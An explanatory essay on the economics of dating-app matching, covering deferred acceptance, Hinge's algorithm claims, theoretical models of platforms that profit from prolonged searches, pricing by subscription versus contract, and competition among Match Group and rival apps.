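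Unlike X's lie, these mistakes can hurt the people who make them but never help them. Someone who skips an attractive profile because a like seems hopeless may be making a similar mistake, if the app works like deferred acceptance.

### What the operator can do without breaking a theorem

All these results assume that participants know whom they can rank. An applicant to medical programmes knows which hospitals exist, but on a dating app the operator decides whom each user can rank.

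If the preferences change so that A and X rank each other first, and so do B and Y, the only stable matching pairs A with X and B with Y. But if the app never shows A and X to each other, or B and Y, then A sees only Y, B sees only X, and deferred acceptance pairs A with Y and B with X. On the lists shown, everyone gets their first choice and the matching is stable, so an auditor who checked the result against those lists would find nothing wrong. Yet if the four met at a party, A and X would leave their partners for each other, and so would B and Y. If the app charges a subscription and the mismatched couples later break up, it may get four subscribers back.

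The app can change who wins by hiding a single pair from each other. Suppose that in the original market, where A and B propose, the app doesn't show A and X to each other. A asks Y, who prefers A to B, so B goes to X. X and Y get their first choices, the same result that X got by lying. The matching is also stable on everyone's true preferences, so no breakup will expose the operator. The app could truthfully announce that A and B propose while arranging for X and Y to win.

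An operator that earns a flat fee for each match has a different incentive. Immorlica and Mahdian cite a theorem that the same people stay single in every stable matching, so the operator collects the same number of fees whichever side proposes. It can earn more only by giving up stability. Suppose A and X rank each other first, B will accept only X, and Y will accept only A. The stable matching pairs A with X and leaves B and Y single. If A would accept Y and X would accept B as second choices, the operator can hide A and X from each other and collect two fees instead of one. B and Y benefit, so the total benefit might even rise, but A and X lose their first choices without ever finding out.

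A platform can have a good reason to leave people out, because a version of deferred acceptance that limits how many people see each profile can reduce congestion. Participants can't use a proof of stability to tell whether the platform left people out for this reason or for profit unless they can also verify who entered the procedure and why others didn't.

### What Hinge says about its algorithm

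Hinge states on its home page that it is built on "an acclaimed Nobel-Prize-winning algorithm" to get people out on dates instead of keeping them on the app. It doesn't name the algorithm there, but in 2024 its website said that its Most Compatible feature ran on "a combination of machine learning and the Nobel-prize-winning Gale Shapley algorithm", according to a passage quoted in chrissuu (2024), *How to Hinge*, a personal blog. Fortune also reported that year that Hinge used a variation of that algorithm.

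Hinge's current explanations don't emphasize Gale and Shapley's procedure. According to Hinge's *What is Most Compatible?*, the app tries to recommend one new person a day, based on both people's dealbreakers, recent activity and patterns in whom people like. The recommendation expires after 24 hours. In a longer account, Hinge describes "a collection of algorithms", including a deep-learning system introduced in 2025 that predicts whom a user might like and who is likely to like them back. The procedure may still be one of these algorithms, but Hinge doesn't explain in these accounts who proposes or whose preferences the procedure uses. The prize recognized work on the theory and design of markets, not evidence that a dating app using the procedure finds people better partners.

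Even if Hinge ran textbook deferred acceptance every night, it would have to use predicted preferences. If the system wrongly predicts that Ann prefers Dan to Carl, it can produce a matching that is stable on its estimates even though Ann and Carl would rather have each other than their assigned partners. This can happen even if nobody has lied or hidden a profile.

Strategy-proofness is also harder to interpret when people don't submit a list. Hinge advises participants not to send too many likes, because it then can't tell whom they want, and not to skip profiles too quickly, because the system may infer that similar people aren't right for them. Someone who chooses "prefer not to say" about wanting children, for example, disappears from the feeds of people who have a dealbreaker on that subject. This advice may be sensible, but it means that participants have to think about how the system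 will interpret their behaviour, which deferred acceptance was supposed to spare the proposers.

Hinge says it reserves some preferences, such as those on height and family plans, for paid subscribers because unlimited dealbreakers would shrink everyone's dating pool. This is a fair point, since more people end up alone when everyone shortens their list. But in Gale and Shapley's model, every participant can leave out anyone they would refuse, and Hinge sells part of that right. X gained by listing only B, and a subscriber who can rule out more people may gain in a similar way, at the expense of people who can't.

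Participants can also ignore the app's recommendations. In deferred acceptance, a receiver holds the best proposal so far until proposals end, and the couples are then final. A Hinge recommendation is only an invitation to look at a profile. If the app recommends Y to A and A isn't interested, the app can suggest someone else to A tomorrow, but it may already have steered B away from Y on the assumption that A would say yes.

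## Models of a platform that earns while its users search

Hagiu and Jullien's intermediary earns more when shoppers make an extra visit, but unlike a dating subscription, it doesn't charge them for the time they spend looking. Three recent models cover platforms that can earn more when users keep searching or return to search again. Gieselmann finds that such a platform may show people unsuitable partners to keep them paying. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, finds conditions under which a platform earns most by introducing everyone it serves to suitable partners, even if it charges them only while they search. Antler, Bird and Fershtman (2024), in *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms*, find that a platform gains from faster introductions but loses from better information about who suits whom.

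All three models assume that the platform is a monopoly and that users know how good the introductions will be. The delays therefore don't depend on deceiving anyone, except in one case where some users overrate themselves.

### One fee for everyone

In Gieselmann's model, everyone agrees on who is desirable, and the platform knows each person's rank. In each period, a user pays a fee or puts up with advertising, and the platform shows them one person. If both accept, they leave as a couple. If not, they can pay or put up with advertising again to see someone else. Users also have a fixed chance of dropping out in each period, for instance if they meet someone elsewhere.

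Suppose high types have a rank of 2 and low types a rank of 1, and each partner in a couple gets a benefit equal to the product of their ranks. Two high types get 4 each, two low types get 1 each, and the partners in a mixed couple get 2 each. One user in ten drops out at the start of each period, before paying. About 605 high types join each side of the market for every 1,000 low types.

If the platform can charge the two types separate, uncapped fees, it charges 4 and 1 and introduces everyone to someone of their own rank (assortative matching) in the first period. It has no reason to delay, because it already collects the whole benefit of each match and some users would drop out while they waited. Users end up no better off than if they had stayed away.

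Now suppose the platform has to charge everyone 0.5. It can earn more by keeping people longer, provided they still think the search is worth the fee. Let *p* be the share of people a user sees who have the user's own rank, and *b* the benefit of matching with one of them. If only those introductions lead to matches, the user's expected gain from searching is

V = 0.9 × (p × b − 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9 × p)

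A high type who sees a low type can get a benefit of 2 by accepting the match. High types therefore hold out for each other only if V is at least 2, which requires at least 36% of the people they see to be high types. Low types only need V to be at least zero, which requires at least half the people they see to be low types. With this mix of newcomers, the platform can lower both shares to their minimums at once. High types then turn down 64% of the people they are introduced to, and low types are turned down in half of their introductions.

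High types now stay for 2.35 periods on average and low types for 1.82, up from one period. The platform's revenue doubles. Because people keep dropping out, the share who find a partner on the platform falls from 90% to 76% for high types and to 82% for low types.

The table compares this result with other fees and ways of choosing introductions. Revenue is per period, from one side of the market.

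| Fee | Whom users see | Periods, high and low types | Revenue | Gain to a high type | Gain to a low type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for high types, 1 for low types | Own rank only | 1 and 1 | 3,080 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for all | Own rank only | 1 and 1 | 720 | 3.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 for all | Anyone, at random | 2.05 and 1.63 | 1,290 | 2.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 for all | The most profitable mix | 2.35 and 1.82 | 1,460 | 2.00 | 0 |
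| 1.60 for all | A low type for every high type | 1 and 1 | 2,320 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 for all | High types only | 1, low types stay away | 2,180 | 0 | 0 |

At a fee of 0.5, users would do better if the platform knew nothing about them and introduced them at random. The platform uses its data to make their search longer than random introductions would. Gieselmann proves more generally that random introductions are almost never the most profitable, so a platform that knows users' ranks has a reason to use them, but not necessarily to help anyone find a partner sooner.

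The last two rows show that a platform free to choose its single fee would earn more by charging 4 and serving only high types than by charging 0.5. It would earn still more by charging about 1.60 and giving every high type a low-ranked partner. At that fee nobody waits, but high types never meet each other. High types gain more from the slow search at 0.5 than from either of the quick matches at higher fees, so speed is a poor measure of whether a platform serves its users.

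Delay is the best policy in this example only if something holds the fee down. Apple caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, and Gieselmann notes that traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times as much. People may also refuse to pay a large sum online before meeting anyone. Even if the platform can charge separate fees, a cap gives it a reason to delay once the high types' fee is below about 1.78. A high type who turns down a low type gives up a benefit of 2 for a 0.9 chance of paying again and getting 4. The two choices are equally good at a fee of 1.78. Above that, a high type would accept the low type, so the wrong introduction would produce a poor match instead of another fee.

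Advertising can have the same effect as a cap because doubling the adverts usually increases annoyance by a larger percentage than revenue. Suppose the revenue from a user in each period is the square root of the annoyance the adverts cause in that period. A user who will tolerate a total annoyance of 4 brings in 2 if the platform causes it all in one period, but 4 if it spreads the annoyance evenly over four. The platform then has a reason to make the search last four periods, unless too many people would drop out first.

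When high types make up a larger share of newcomers than in the example, the platform may also get some high types to settle for low types. The prospect of a high-type partner keeps low types searching longer. This creates mismatched couples as well as delay.

### Users who overrate themselves

People who overestimate their own desirability can make a long search profitable for the platform even if it can charge whatever it likes. Gieselmann adds some low types who believe they are high types and never learn otherwise. The platform and everyone they meet can identify them.

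With the same numbers, the platform could charge 4 to everyone who believes they are a high type and match them all in the first period, collecting 3.6 from each after allowing for dropouts. Or it could cut that fee to 1.78, which makes waiting for a high-ranked partner seem worthwhile, and introduce the overconfident low types to one another. It would still immediately match real high types with each other and the remaining low types with each other. Each overconfident user considers the other beneath them, refuses, and pays again. They never find a partner, and they drop out after ten periods on average, having paid 16.

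The lower fee costs the platform 2 for each real high type and brings in an extra 12.4 from each overconfident user. With 605 high types, the platform breaks even if about 98 of the 1,000 low types are overconfident, or about 10%. Gieselmann's summary formula gives a threshold of about 8%. If fewer people drop out in each period, overconfident users stay longer and the platform needs fewer of them to break even.

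This case comes closest to the popular suspicion that dating apps make their money from people who never find anyone. There is good evidence that people misjudge how long a search will take. Johannes Spinnewijn (2015) and Andreas Mueller and colleagues (2021) found that unemployed people overestimate how quickly they will find work, and Mueller's team found that they don't revise their expectations enough as time passes. Gieselmann also cites reports that fewer than 10% of Tinder's users account for a disproportionate share of its revenue, but heavy spenders may be rich or keen, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence.

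The assumption that people never learn is also strong, because someone who sees ten unsuitable people in a row may start to wonder why. If overconfident users revised their opinion of themselves after three introductions, the platform would collect at most three fees from each, or 5.3, instead of an average of 16. It would then need many more overconfident users to make up for the lower fee. The assumption that the platform can identify these users seems more realistic, since an AI matchmaker can compare the people someone likes with the people who like them back.

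### Why mismatching people can cost the platform money

Wittbrodt makes the opposite assumption about information. Users know their own rank, but the platform doesn't, so it offers two plans, each with its own fee and mix of partners, and lets users choose. The platform controls whom people meet but can't make them accept each other. Couples also separate at random after a while, and both people return to the search.

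A railway that can't tell rich travellers from poor ones may make second class uncomfortable so that the rich buy first-class tickets. A matching platform can't keep high types off its cheap plan by giving low types unsuitable partners, because those partners would be high types, and adding them would make the plan more attractive to other high types. The cheap plan is least attractive to high types when it includes none of them, which is also the assortative mix.

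Suppose two low types together produce a benefit of $200 a month, a mixed couple $400 and two high types $800. Partners bargain over how to divide the benefit. Replacing a low type with a high type adds $200 to a match with a low type, but $400 to a match with a high type. High types therefore have more to gain than low types from any high-ranked partners on the cheap plan.

Suppose also that 30% of users are high types, and that finding a partner takes twice as long as a match lasts. If everyone meets only people of their own type, being on the platform is worth $33 a month to a low type and $133 to a high type. The platform can charge low types the full $33. It can't charge high types $133, because a high type who took the low types' plan would get $40 more in value than the plan's fee. The most it can charge them is $93, which leaves them the same $40, called an information rent in economics.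 From 100 users, it collects $5,130 a month.

If a fifth of the people on the cheap plan's list are high types, nearly half the introductions on the expensive plan must now be to low types, because every meeting involves two people.

| | Own rank only | With mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the cheap plan | $33 | $38 |
| Fee for the expensive plan | $93 | $60 |
| Amount left to each high type | $40 | $48 |
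| Revenue from 100 users | $5,130 | $4,430 |

The platform loses in two ways when it mismatches users. Two mixed couples produce $800 in total, while a couple of two high types and a couple of two low types together produce $1,000. The platform also has to leave each high type a larger share of the benefit. Wittbrodt proves that both effects make mismatching less profitable whenever low types are willing to accept each other.

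The platform may still refuse to serve low types. Without a cheap plan to switch to, high types would pay the full $133. In this example, dropping the cheap plan is profitable if more than 45% of users are high types. Excluding low types is the only inefficiency left in the model, because everyone the platform serves meets the right kind of partner.

In this example, people pay every month, whether or not they have a partner. Wittbrodt shows that the result also holds if they pay only while searching. Gieselmann's example differs because its fixed fee left users with some benefit that the platform could collect only by making them pay more often. Here the platform sets the fee for each plan, and people who expect a longer search will pay less per month.

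The result changes if the platform can also control how quickly people on each plan meet others. It can then make the cheap plan less tempting by slowing it down, without adding high types to it. Wittbrodt finds that when high and low types turn each other down, the platform introduces high types as fast as it can but may slow introductions for low types.

### When low types hold out for someone better

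Wittbrodt's main result depends on a "no-holdout condition", which ensures that low types never refuse each other in the hope of meeting a high type. Let *T* be the average time it takes to find a partner on the assortative platform and *L* the average length of a match, reduced somewhat if people care less about the distant future. The condition can then be written as

benefit of a low-ranked couple > 2L / (2T + L) × benefit of a mixed couple

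In the example, *T* is twice *L*, so a low-ranked couple must produce more than 40% of what a mixed couple does. It produces 50%, so the condition holds. The condition would fail if searching took less than 1.5 times as long as a match lasts.

This requirement is hard to meet when relationships or jobs last a long time. If *T* is less than half of *L*, the fraction in the formula is greater than 1, and no low-ranked couple can meet the condition because a mixed couple always produces more. For a job that lasts four years on average and a worker who discounts the future at 5% a year, the condition can be met only if the search takes more than 20 months, and few people look for work that long. An assortative platform might still be the most profitable in such a market, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

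Wittbrodt gives an example in which it isn't. Half of users are high types. A mixed couple produces 50 times as much as two low types, and two high types produce twice as much as a mixed couple. The platform earns most by directing people mainly towards the other type. When 90% of each type's search is directed this way, low types refuse each other and wait for high types. Low types then spend about five times as much time single as they would with assortative introductions, and high types about a fifth as much, because more low types are available when a high type is looking.

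Revenue is 55% higher than if the platform served high types alone, and more than three times what it would earn by serving both types assortatively. But total output falls by at least 0.9%, so the extra revenue doesn't come from making better use of people's time. The platform keeps low types waiting mainly because high types will pay for their availability.

Mismatch can also benefit users as a whole when low types hold out. In Wittbrodt's second example, a planner who cared only about total output would direct a little over half of each type's search towards the other type. Output would be about 4.5% higher than with assortative introductions, because high types would spend less time alone. An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from mismatched introductions alone that a platform was putting revenue first.

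### When failed couples come back

In the model by Antler and colleagues, people differ in taste and have no common ranking of partners. The benefit of a match depends on how similar the partners' tastes are. The platform can tell whether two people are similar enough to be worth introducing, but not exactly how well they would suit each other. Couples learn this by spending time together after they leave the platform. If the fit is too poor, they separate and can pay to search again.

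The first search is free, so the platform earns only from people whose relationships fail. If a share γ of matches last, the platform's average income from each user is

(1/γ − 1) × fee

If the platform charges $30 each time a user returns, it earns $30 per user when half of matches last, but only $10 when three quarters do. A higher fee brings in more from each return, but more couples stay together to avoid paying it.

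Faster introductions make people choosier about whom they stay with, because finding someone else takes less time. More couples separate, more people come back, and the platform earns more. Better information about fit also makes people choosier, since their next partner is likely to be better, but it improves their current match too. Antler and colleagues show that the improvement in the current match has the stronger effect, so more matches last and the platform earns less.

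An example with extremely patient users shows how far interests can diverge. Suppose the best possible partner is worth 100 a month, the worst partner the platform would introduce is worth 20, and matches are spread evenly between those values. At the most profitable fee, couples separate if their match is worth less than 60, as half of them are. On average, people pay the fee once and end up with a partner worth 80 a month. The fee costs them the equivalent of 10 a month permanently, which leaves them with 70.

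Now suppose the platform can predict fit well enough to exclude anyone worth less than 60. At the most profitable fee, half of couples still separate, but they now do so when the match is worth less than 80. People end up with a partner worth 90 on average, and the fee falls to the equivalent of 5 a month. Users gain 15, but the platform loses half its income, so it would rather not have the better predictions, even if they were free.

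If the platform could charge newcomers for the full value of the service, the better predictions would raise its income from 80 to 90, so it would want them. The free first search therefore matters as much as couples coming back. Antler and colleagues defend the assumption of a free first search as common in search models and similar to the free trials many platforms offer.

They also argue that the results carry over to a monthly fee. For faster search, this holds only if the platform raises the fee as searches get shorter. If the fee stays at $30 a month, halving the search time also halves what a returning user pays, and the platform may no longer want to speed up searches. Advertising creates a similar problem, because people who find a partner sooner see fewer adverts. Antler and colleagues show only that their results hold when advertising income is small.

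They suggest that this could explain why dating apps show people so many unlikely matches despite much better machine learning. But predicting how two people will get on after they meet may be difficult, and the same pattern would appear if the apps were making the best matches they could. The model also limits the platform to a simple filter and random introductions among those who pass it, so the platform can't keep a particularly good partner for later, as Gieselmann's could.

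### Which assumptions produce the disagreement

Gieselmann and Wittbrodt disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both find that assortative introductions can be the most profitable if the platform can charge each type a separate, uncapped fee. They differ mainly in what limits the fee. A cap set by Apple is the same however the platform matches people, so the platform can get around it by collecting the fee more often. In Wittbrodt's model, the limit is the temptation to choose the cheap plan, and mismatching people tightens that limit.

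In Wittbrodt's model, couples separate by chance, so a poor introduction doesn't bring anyone back to the platform sooner. In the model by Antler and colleagues, couples separate because they don't suit each other, which gives the platform an incentive to make imprecise predictions.

Most dating apps sell a few standard subscriptions and don't openly charge people according to how desirable they are, so their pricing looks more like Gieselmann's single fee. They also win back many users whose relationships have failed, which looks more like the repeat business in the model by Antler and colleagues. Competition or one price for the whole search could change the incentives in both models. Wittbrodt's assumptions fit better where a platform can price each plan freely and matches are short compared with the time it takes to find them.

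| | Gieselmann | Wittbrodt | Antler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users differ | In rank | In rank | In taste |
| What the platform knows | Everyone's rank | Only which plan each person chooses | Roughly how well two people would fit |
| What limits its income | A single fee, a cap, or reliance on adverts | High types can choose the cheap plan | The first search is free |
| Why couples separate | They don't | Chance | Poor fit |
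| What earns the most | Poor introductions that prolong the search | Suitable introductions, sometimes for high types only | Fast introductions with imprecise information about fit |
| What could reverse the result | Separate fees with no cap, if users judge their own rank correctly | Low types who hold out for high types | Charging newcomers the full value of the service |

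## How the form of payment and competition change the platform's incentive

Someone who pays $30 a month and has a 10% chance each month of finding a lasting match will subscribe for ten months on average and pay $300. If the platform improves its matchmaker and raises the chance to 20%, the average subscription lasts five months and the platform earns $150 from each subscriber, half as much as before.

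That calculation keeps the price at $30, although people should be willing to pay more for a better service. In the model of Cui and Hamilton (2022), in *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms*, the most a subscriber will pay per month is

value of a lasting match × chance of finding one that month

If a lasting match is worth $300 to someone, a 10% chance of finding one each month is worth $30 a month, and a 20% chance is worth $60. The search takes ten months on average at 10% and five at 20%, so a platform that charges these prices collects an average of $300 either way. As long as people don't lose interest while they search, it loses nothing by finding partners faster. The platform's interests conflict with its users' when prices don't rise with the quality of the matching.

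There are reasons to expect they won't. People can't see their chance of a lasting match before they subscribe, and they would struggle to estimate it afterwards, so an app that doubled the chance couldn't easily charge double. Also, $300 is very little for a life partner. Someone who valued one at $3,000 would pay up to $300 a month for a 10% chance, about ten times what a typical app charges. So something other than the value of a partner seems to limit prices.

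### One price for the whole search

Cui and Hamilton compare subscriptions with contract pricing, in which the customer pays one agreed price and the platform makes introductions until the customer finds a partner or the candidates run out. A monopoly sells one or the other. The longer people search, the less they value finding someone.

Suppose a partner is worth $300 to a customer at the start and about 10% less each month, the customer has a 10% chance of finding one each month, candidates never run out, and serving a customer costs the platform nothing. Almost everyone would soon cancel a $30 monthly subscription, because the chance of finding a partner that month would be worth less than the fee. The most profitable price is $15 a month. Customers pay it until a partner is worth half as much as at the start, after about seven months, and by then half of them have found someone. The platform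 can charge up to $150 for a contract, because that is what a partner will be worth, on average, by the time the customer finds one.

| | Subscription | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price | $15 a month | $150 once |
| Average time on the platform | 5 months | 10 months |
| Share who find a partner | Half | Everyone |
| Revenue per customer | $75 | $150 |
| Benefit left to the customer after paying | $37.50 | $0 |

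Subscribers and contract customers both pay an average of $15 per month of searching, but contract customers stay until they succeed. Cui and Hamilton prove that contracts earn at least as much as subscriptions, and match at least as many people, if running costs are low and matching is slow. When the pool of candidates is large, matching counts as slow if people lose interest at least as fast as they find partners. Cui and Hamilton think this describes dating apps, since most people who try one don't find a serious relationship there.

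They call contracts a win-win, but that counts matches and leaves out what people pay for them. In the example, the contract customer pays as much as the benefit is worth, while the subscriber keeps a quarter of the value that a contract would have produced. If some people valued a partner more than others did, those who valued one most would keep something under a contract too.

When all customers are alike and serving them costs nothing, a subscription earns this share of what a contract would:

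(1 + *m*/*d*)^(−*d*/*m*)

*m* is the monthly rate at which people find partners, and *d* is the rate at which they lose interest. The share is a half when the two rates are equal, as in the example, and approaches 1 when people are very patient. It approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, when they lose interest much faster than they find partners. Cui and Hamilton prove that it can't fall below this limit for any running cost, pool size or mix of customers.

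Running costs can reverse the comparison, because a contract obliges the platform to keep serving people through a long search. In the example, subscriptions earn more once a customer costs over about $12 a month to serve. Actual practice is the opposite, with human matchmakers, whose time is expensive, often selling contracts and apps that can serve another user for almost nothing selling subscriptions.

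### The order of introductions

Cui and Hamilton then let the platform predict which candidates a customer is likely to pair up with and choose the order in which to show them. The customer knows only the average chance of pairing up. The platform earns most by showing the least promising candidates first if it sells subscriptions, and the most promising first if it sells contracts.

In one of their examples, restated here in dollars, a partner is worth $100 and the app has two months' worth of candidates. One month's candidates offer no chance of a partner, and the other month's offer a 63% chance. Judging by the average success rate, the customer will pay $50 a month until they find someone. If the good candidates come first, the app collects $50 on average. If they come second, it collects $50 for the first month and about $32 on average for the second, or about $82 in total.

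The customer pays an average of $82 for a 63% chance of something worth $100, an average loss of about $19. Anyone who knew the order would refuse to sign up, so this result, unlike the delays in most of Gieselmann's model, depends on customers not knowing it. It also assumes that customers don't start to doubt the average after a month of hopeless candidates. In Cui and Hamilton's simulations, the subscription seller gains most from choosing the order when most of the pool is unpromising, which they suspect is usually the case.

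Contract pricing removes the platform's reward for delay, but it gives the platform a weaker reason to hurry than this comparison suggests. The customer in the example would pay $63 for a contract whichever candidates came first, so the order doesn't change the seller's revenue. In the model, a contract seller gains from speed only by saving on the cost of serving the customer. That saving may be large for a human matchmaker, but it is close to zero for an app.

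### Why subscriptions persist

Cui and Hamilton suggest that one reason subscriptions are popular is that a platform that can't enforce contracts can still earn at least 37% of the profit contracts would bring in. But giving up as much as 63% of the profit would be a strong reason to look for an alternative, so the practical difficulties with contracts probably explain more of the popularity.

If customers pay in advance, they hand a large sum to a company that then has no financial reason to work for them. If they pay afterwards, the price is as hard to collect as any success fee in dating. Cui and Hamilton suggest working with governments, which hold marriage records, and mention state-backed matchmaking in Japan and Singapore. Marriage records would still miss couples who don't marry. Selective Search, an expensive matchmaking firm, avoids the problem by promising a fixed number of introductions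 over a set period. Its customers can check that they got them, but not whether better ones were available.

Longer subscriptions are a compromise that many services already sell. *Optimizing Price Menus for Duration Discounts* describes a randomized experiment at a major dating site that varied both the overall price level and the discount for committing to a longer plan. The experiment was meant to sell more subscriptions and move buyers towards the more profitable plans, but longer plans also change how much the site loses when someone finds a partner. If a six-month plan costs $120 and subscribers have a 10% monthly chance of a lasting match, 53% are still searching when it ends. If those still searching always renew, the site earns about $256 per person. With a 20% chance, only 26% are still searching after six months and the site earns about $163. Doubling the chance therefore reduces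 the site's income by 36%, compared with half under monthly billing, because the site keeps the money for the months that people no longer need.

### Investment in better matching

The calculations so far compare two match rates without accounting for competition. In *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) model matchmakers that choose how effective to make their technology. They find that a matchmaker with more power over prices provides worse technology when customers value the service highly.

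This differs from the opening example, where the freedom to raise prices removed the conflict. Pricing power lets the platform charge more for a better service, but it also makes each extra month of a customer's search worth more to the platform. These two effects cancel exactly in the opening example, but Wu and colleagues find that the second can outweigh the first. Intense competition keeps profit margins thin, so a matchmaker loses less when a customer leaves with a partner, and a rival with better technology is a greater threat.

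Network effects weaken a platform's incentive to match people well, because couples who leave shrink the pool. In *Demand with network externalities*, Sullivan (2022) used the browsing records of American households from 2007 and 2008 to estimate that a dating site's users valued a 10% increase in its membership at $6.34 a month, about a third of the most popular site's price. A site that found partners faster and shrank as a result might have to charge its remaining users less.

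Wu and colleagues also find that patient customers lead competing matchmakers to choose ineffective technology. These customers will stay with a cheap service that works slowly, so a better one would attract few of them. In Cui and Hamilton's model, where the rate of matching is fixed, patience closes the gap in profit between subscriptions and contracts. But patience can make the service worse when platforms choose the rate.

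Two of the three economists described a case of this in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* A senior recruiting executive had complained to them that good matching technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them, and the firm experimented with less effective technology. This is a single anecdote, and the economists don't name the firm or give the experiment's result. They add that they aren't accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing poor technology, since a firm that couldn't satisfy its customers wouldn't last.

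### Charging more for fewer choices

Competing platforms can differ in what they offer, not just in price. Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım (2017), in *Competing by Restricting Choice*, set out to explain why eHarmony, which limited how many people its members could see, charged an average of 25% more than Match.com, which didn't. The gap in list prices was wider, with Sullivan giving 2007 monthly prices of $59.95 for eHarmony and $34.99 for Match.com.

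In their model, each person sees *N* candidates and makes one offer, and two people pair up only if they choose each other. Tastes are independent, so the chosen candidate is equally likely to pick any of the *N* people they have seen, or nobody. The chance of acceptance is therefore

1 / (*N* + 1)

It is a half with one candidate and a fifth with four. Seeing more candidates improves the best one you find, but those candidates also see more of your competitors.

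The balance between these effects depends on how content someone is to stay single. Suppose the values of possible partners are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person who gets nothing from being single expects a benefit of 0.25 with one candidate and 0.16 with four. A person for whom being single is worth 0.8 rarely meets anyone better, and gains about 30% more with four candidates than with one. People eager for a match will pay extra for a platform with fewer choices, and the high price also keeps out people who are happy alone and would probably have turned them down.

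This explanation doesn't require a better algorithm, so a high price for a few selected introductions isn't much evidence that the platform has one. Halaburda and colleagues suggest that headhunters and estate agents could charge more than open listings for the same reason. But the explanation holds only if everyone's choices are limited. Tinder's Chemistry shows a user one curated person a day, but if that person can keep swiping elsewhere in the app, the user faces as much competition as before.

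It also requires people to stick to one platform, as Halaburda and colleagues assume, and to disagree about who is attractive. If everyone agreed completely, and the most attractive people were also the most content to be single, nobody in the model would care how many candidates they saw. In simulations where people partly agreed, the main results still held.

### How much dating apps compete

Groundwork Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, describes dozens of dating apps for almost every kind of user, but many have the same owner. Gilbert's *Antitrust and Commitment Issues* (2019) reports that Match Group had bought 25 rival apps in a decade and ran more than 45 dating sites. The Daily Upside's *Taking Swipes at Online Dating* cites Sensor Tower figures that put Match Group's five largest American brands at about 65% of the market and Bumble at 26%. If people who left Tinder moved to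 the other apps in proportion to those shares, half would end up on another Match Group app.

Sullivan's estimates suggest why the company has kept so many brands. A single owner of the two largest sites of 2007–2008 would have earned more by running them separately than by merging them, because the sites appealed to different people. Sullivan also finds that a monopoly would have harmed users overall, since higher prices would have outweighed the benefit of a larger membership.

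At that time 81% of people who used a dating site used only one. Using several seems to be more common now. *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026) reports extensive use of multiple platforms in both of its datasets. In the credit card data behind Earnest Analytics' *Bumble adding Tinder customers in dating app market*, 30% of Tinder's customers also used Bumble in June 2023, up from 25% a year earlier, and just over 5% used Hinge or Match.com. These figures don't show whether people treat the apps as substitutes. Someone who pays for both may see Bumble as an addition to Tinder and keep both when one raises its price. Measuring competition would require knowing how many Tinder subscribers switch to Bumble when Tinder gets worse or more expensive.

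An app gains less from delaying a match when its subscriber also uses a competing app. Suppose someone pays $30 a month for each of two apps and has a 10% monthly chance of finding a partner on each. The search ends when either succeeds, which takes 5.3 months on average, so each app earns $158. If one app cuts its chance to 5%, the search takes 6.9 months and that app earns $207, a gain of 31%. If the subscriber used only that app, the same cut would double its income.

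Who owns the second app can matter as much as whether people use one. The other app also earns an extra $49 from the delay, so a company that owned both would collect both gains and have twice as much reason to slow one of them down. If the subscriber noticed and cancelled the slower app, an independent owner would lose the customer, but a joint owner would still have the other subscription.

### Couples who recommend the app

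Match Group appeals to word of mouth, as McLeod did at Hinge. A spokesperson told Planet Money's *The dating app paradox* that good experiences lead users to "champion our brands" and that successful outcomes, not engagement, drive the business. In the opening example, the faster match pays only if it brings in one further subscriber, worth $150.

That requirement falls if new subscribers recruit others. *Referral Contagion* (American Marketing Association, 2026) summarizes research by Rachel Gershon and Zhenling Jiang, who found that referred customers are more profitable than others and more likely to make referrals themselves. The research wasn't about dating, but the same arithmetic applies. If each faster match brings in half a subscriber on average, and each new subscriber does the same, the platform gains $150 + $75 + $37.50 and so on, for a total of $300, which is enough to cover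 the loss.

Word of mouth gives the platform a reason to produce happy couples, but it rewards speed only if a faster match brings in subscribers that a slower one wouldn't have. In the opening example everyone eventually finds a partner, and a couple who met after ten months can recommend the app too. A faster match therefore adds subscribers only if people are more enthusiastic about a short search or if a long one makes them give up.

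Suppose 10% of subscribers give up each month. If subscribers also have a 10% chance each month of finding a lasting match, half of them find a partner and the platform earns $150 per subscriber. If that chance is 20%, two thirds find a partner and the platform earns $100 per subscriber. The faster service is more profitable only if each person who finds a partner brings in more than one new subscriber, even when the calculation includes revenue from the newcomers' own recruits. At Match Group, where a fifth of users pay, each person who finds a partner would have to persuade about five people to join.

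People who are still searching are unlikely to do much of this recruiting. *Referral Programs for Platform Growth* (2018) points out that users of dating sites benefit from a larger market but, unlike Facebook's users, have no incentive to invite their close friends. Some platforms pay for referrals for this reason. Couples who have left no longer have rivals, so they may be better advocates, but their recommendation won't always benefit the app that introduced them. A friend who hears about a couple who met on Hinge may sign up for Bumble. Match Group owns so many brands that it is more likely than a small company to own the app the friend chooses, so the concentration that protects it from competitors also gives it more to gain from happy couples.

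## Controlled experiments on dating algorithms

The models so far predict what a profit-seeking matchmaker would do, but not how real people would respond to one. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this. It compared an algorithm that made people as well off as possible with one that brought them back as often as possible, but the participants were playing a game for money in which slot machines stood in for partners. Experiments on real dating services have addressed narrower questions, such as which features and rankings produce more matches.

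### A platform that maximizes return visits

In the model behind the game, a platform gives each user a match worth between 0 and 1. Someone whose match is worth nothing gives up on the platform for good, and someone with a perfect match has no reason to come back. The chance of returning is therefore highest somewhere in between. In the main example, where *u* is the value of the match, it is

chance of returning = u × (1 − u)

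This is 25% for a match worth 0.5 and 9% for a match worth 0.9. In the long run, a user whose matches are always worth 0.5 spends 20% of the time looking for a partner on the platform, compared with 8% for a user whose matches are always worth 0.9. A platform that wants as many active users as possible would choose the match worth 0.5.

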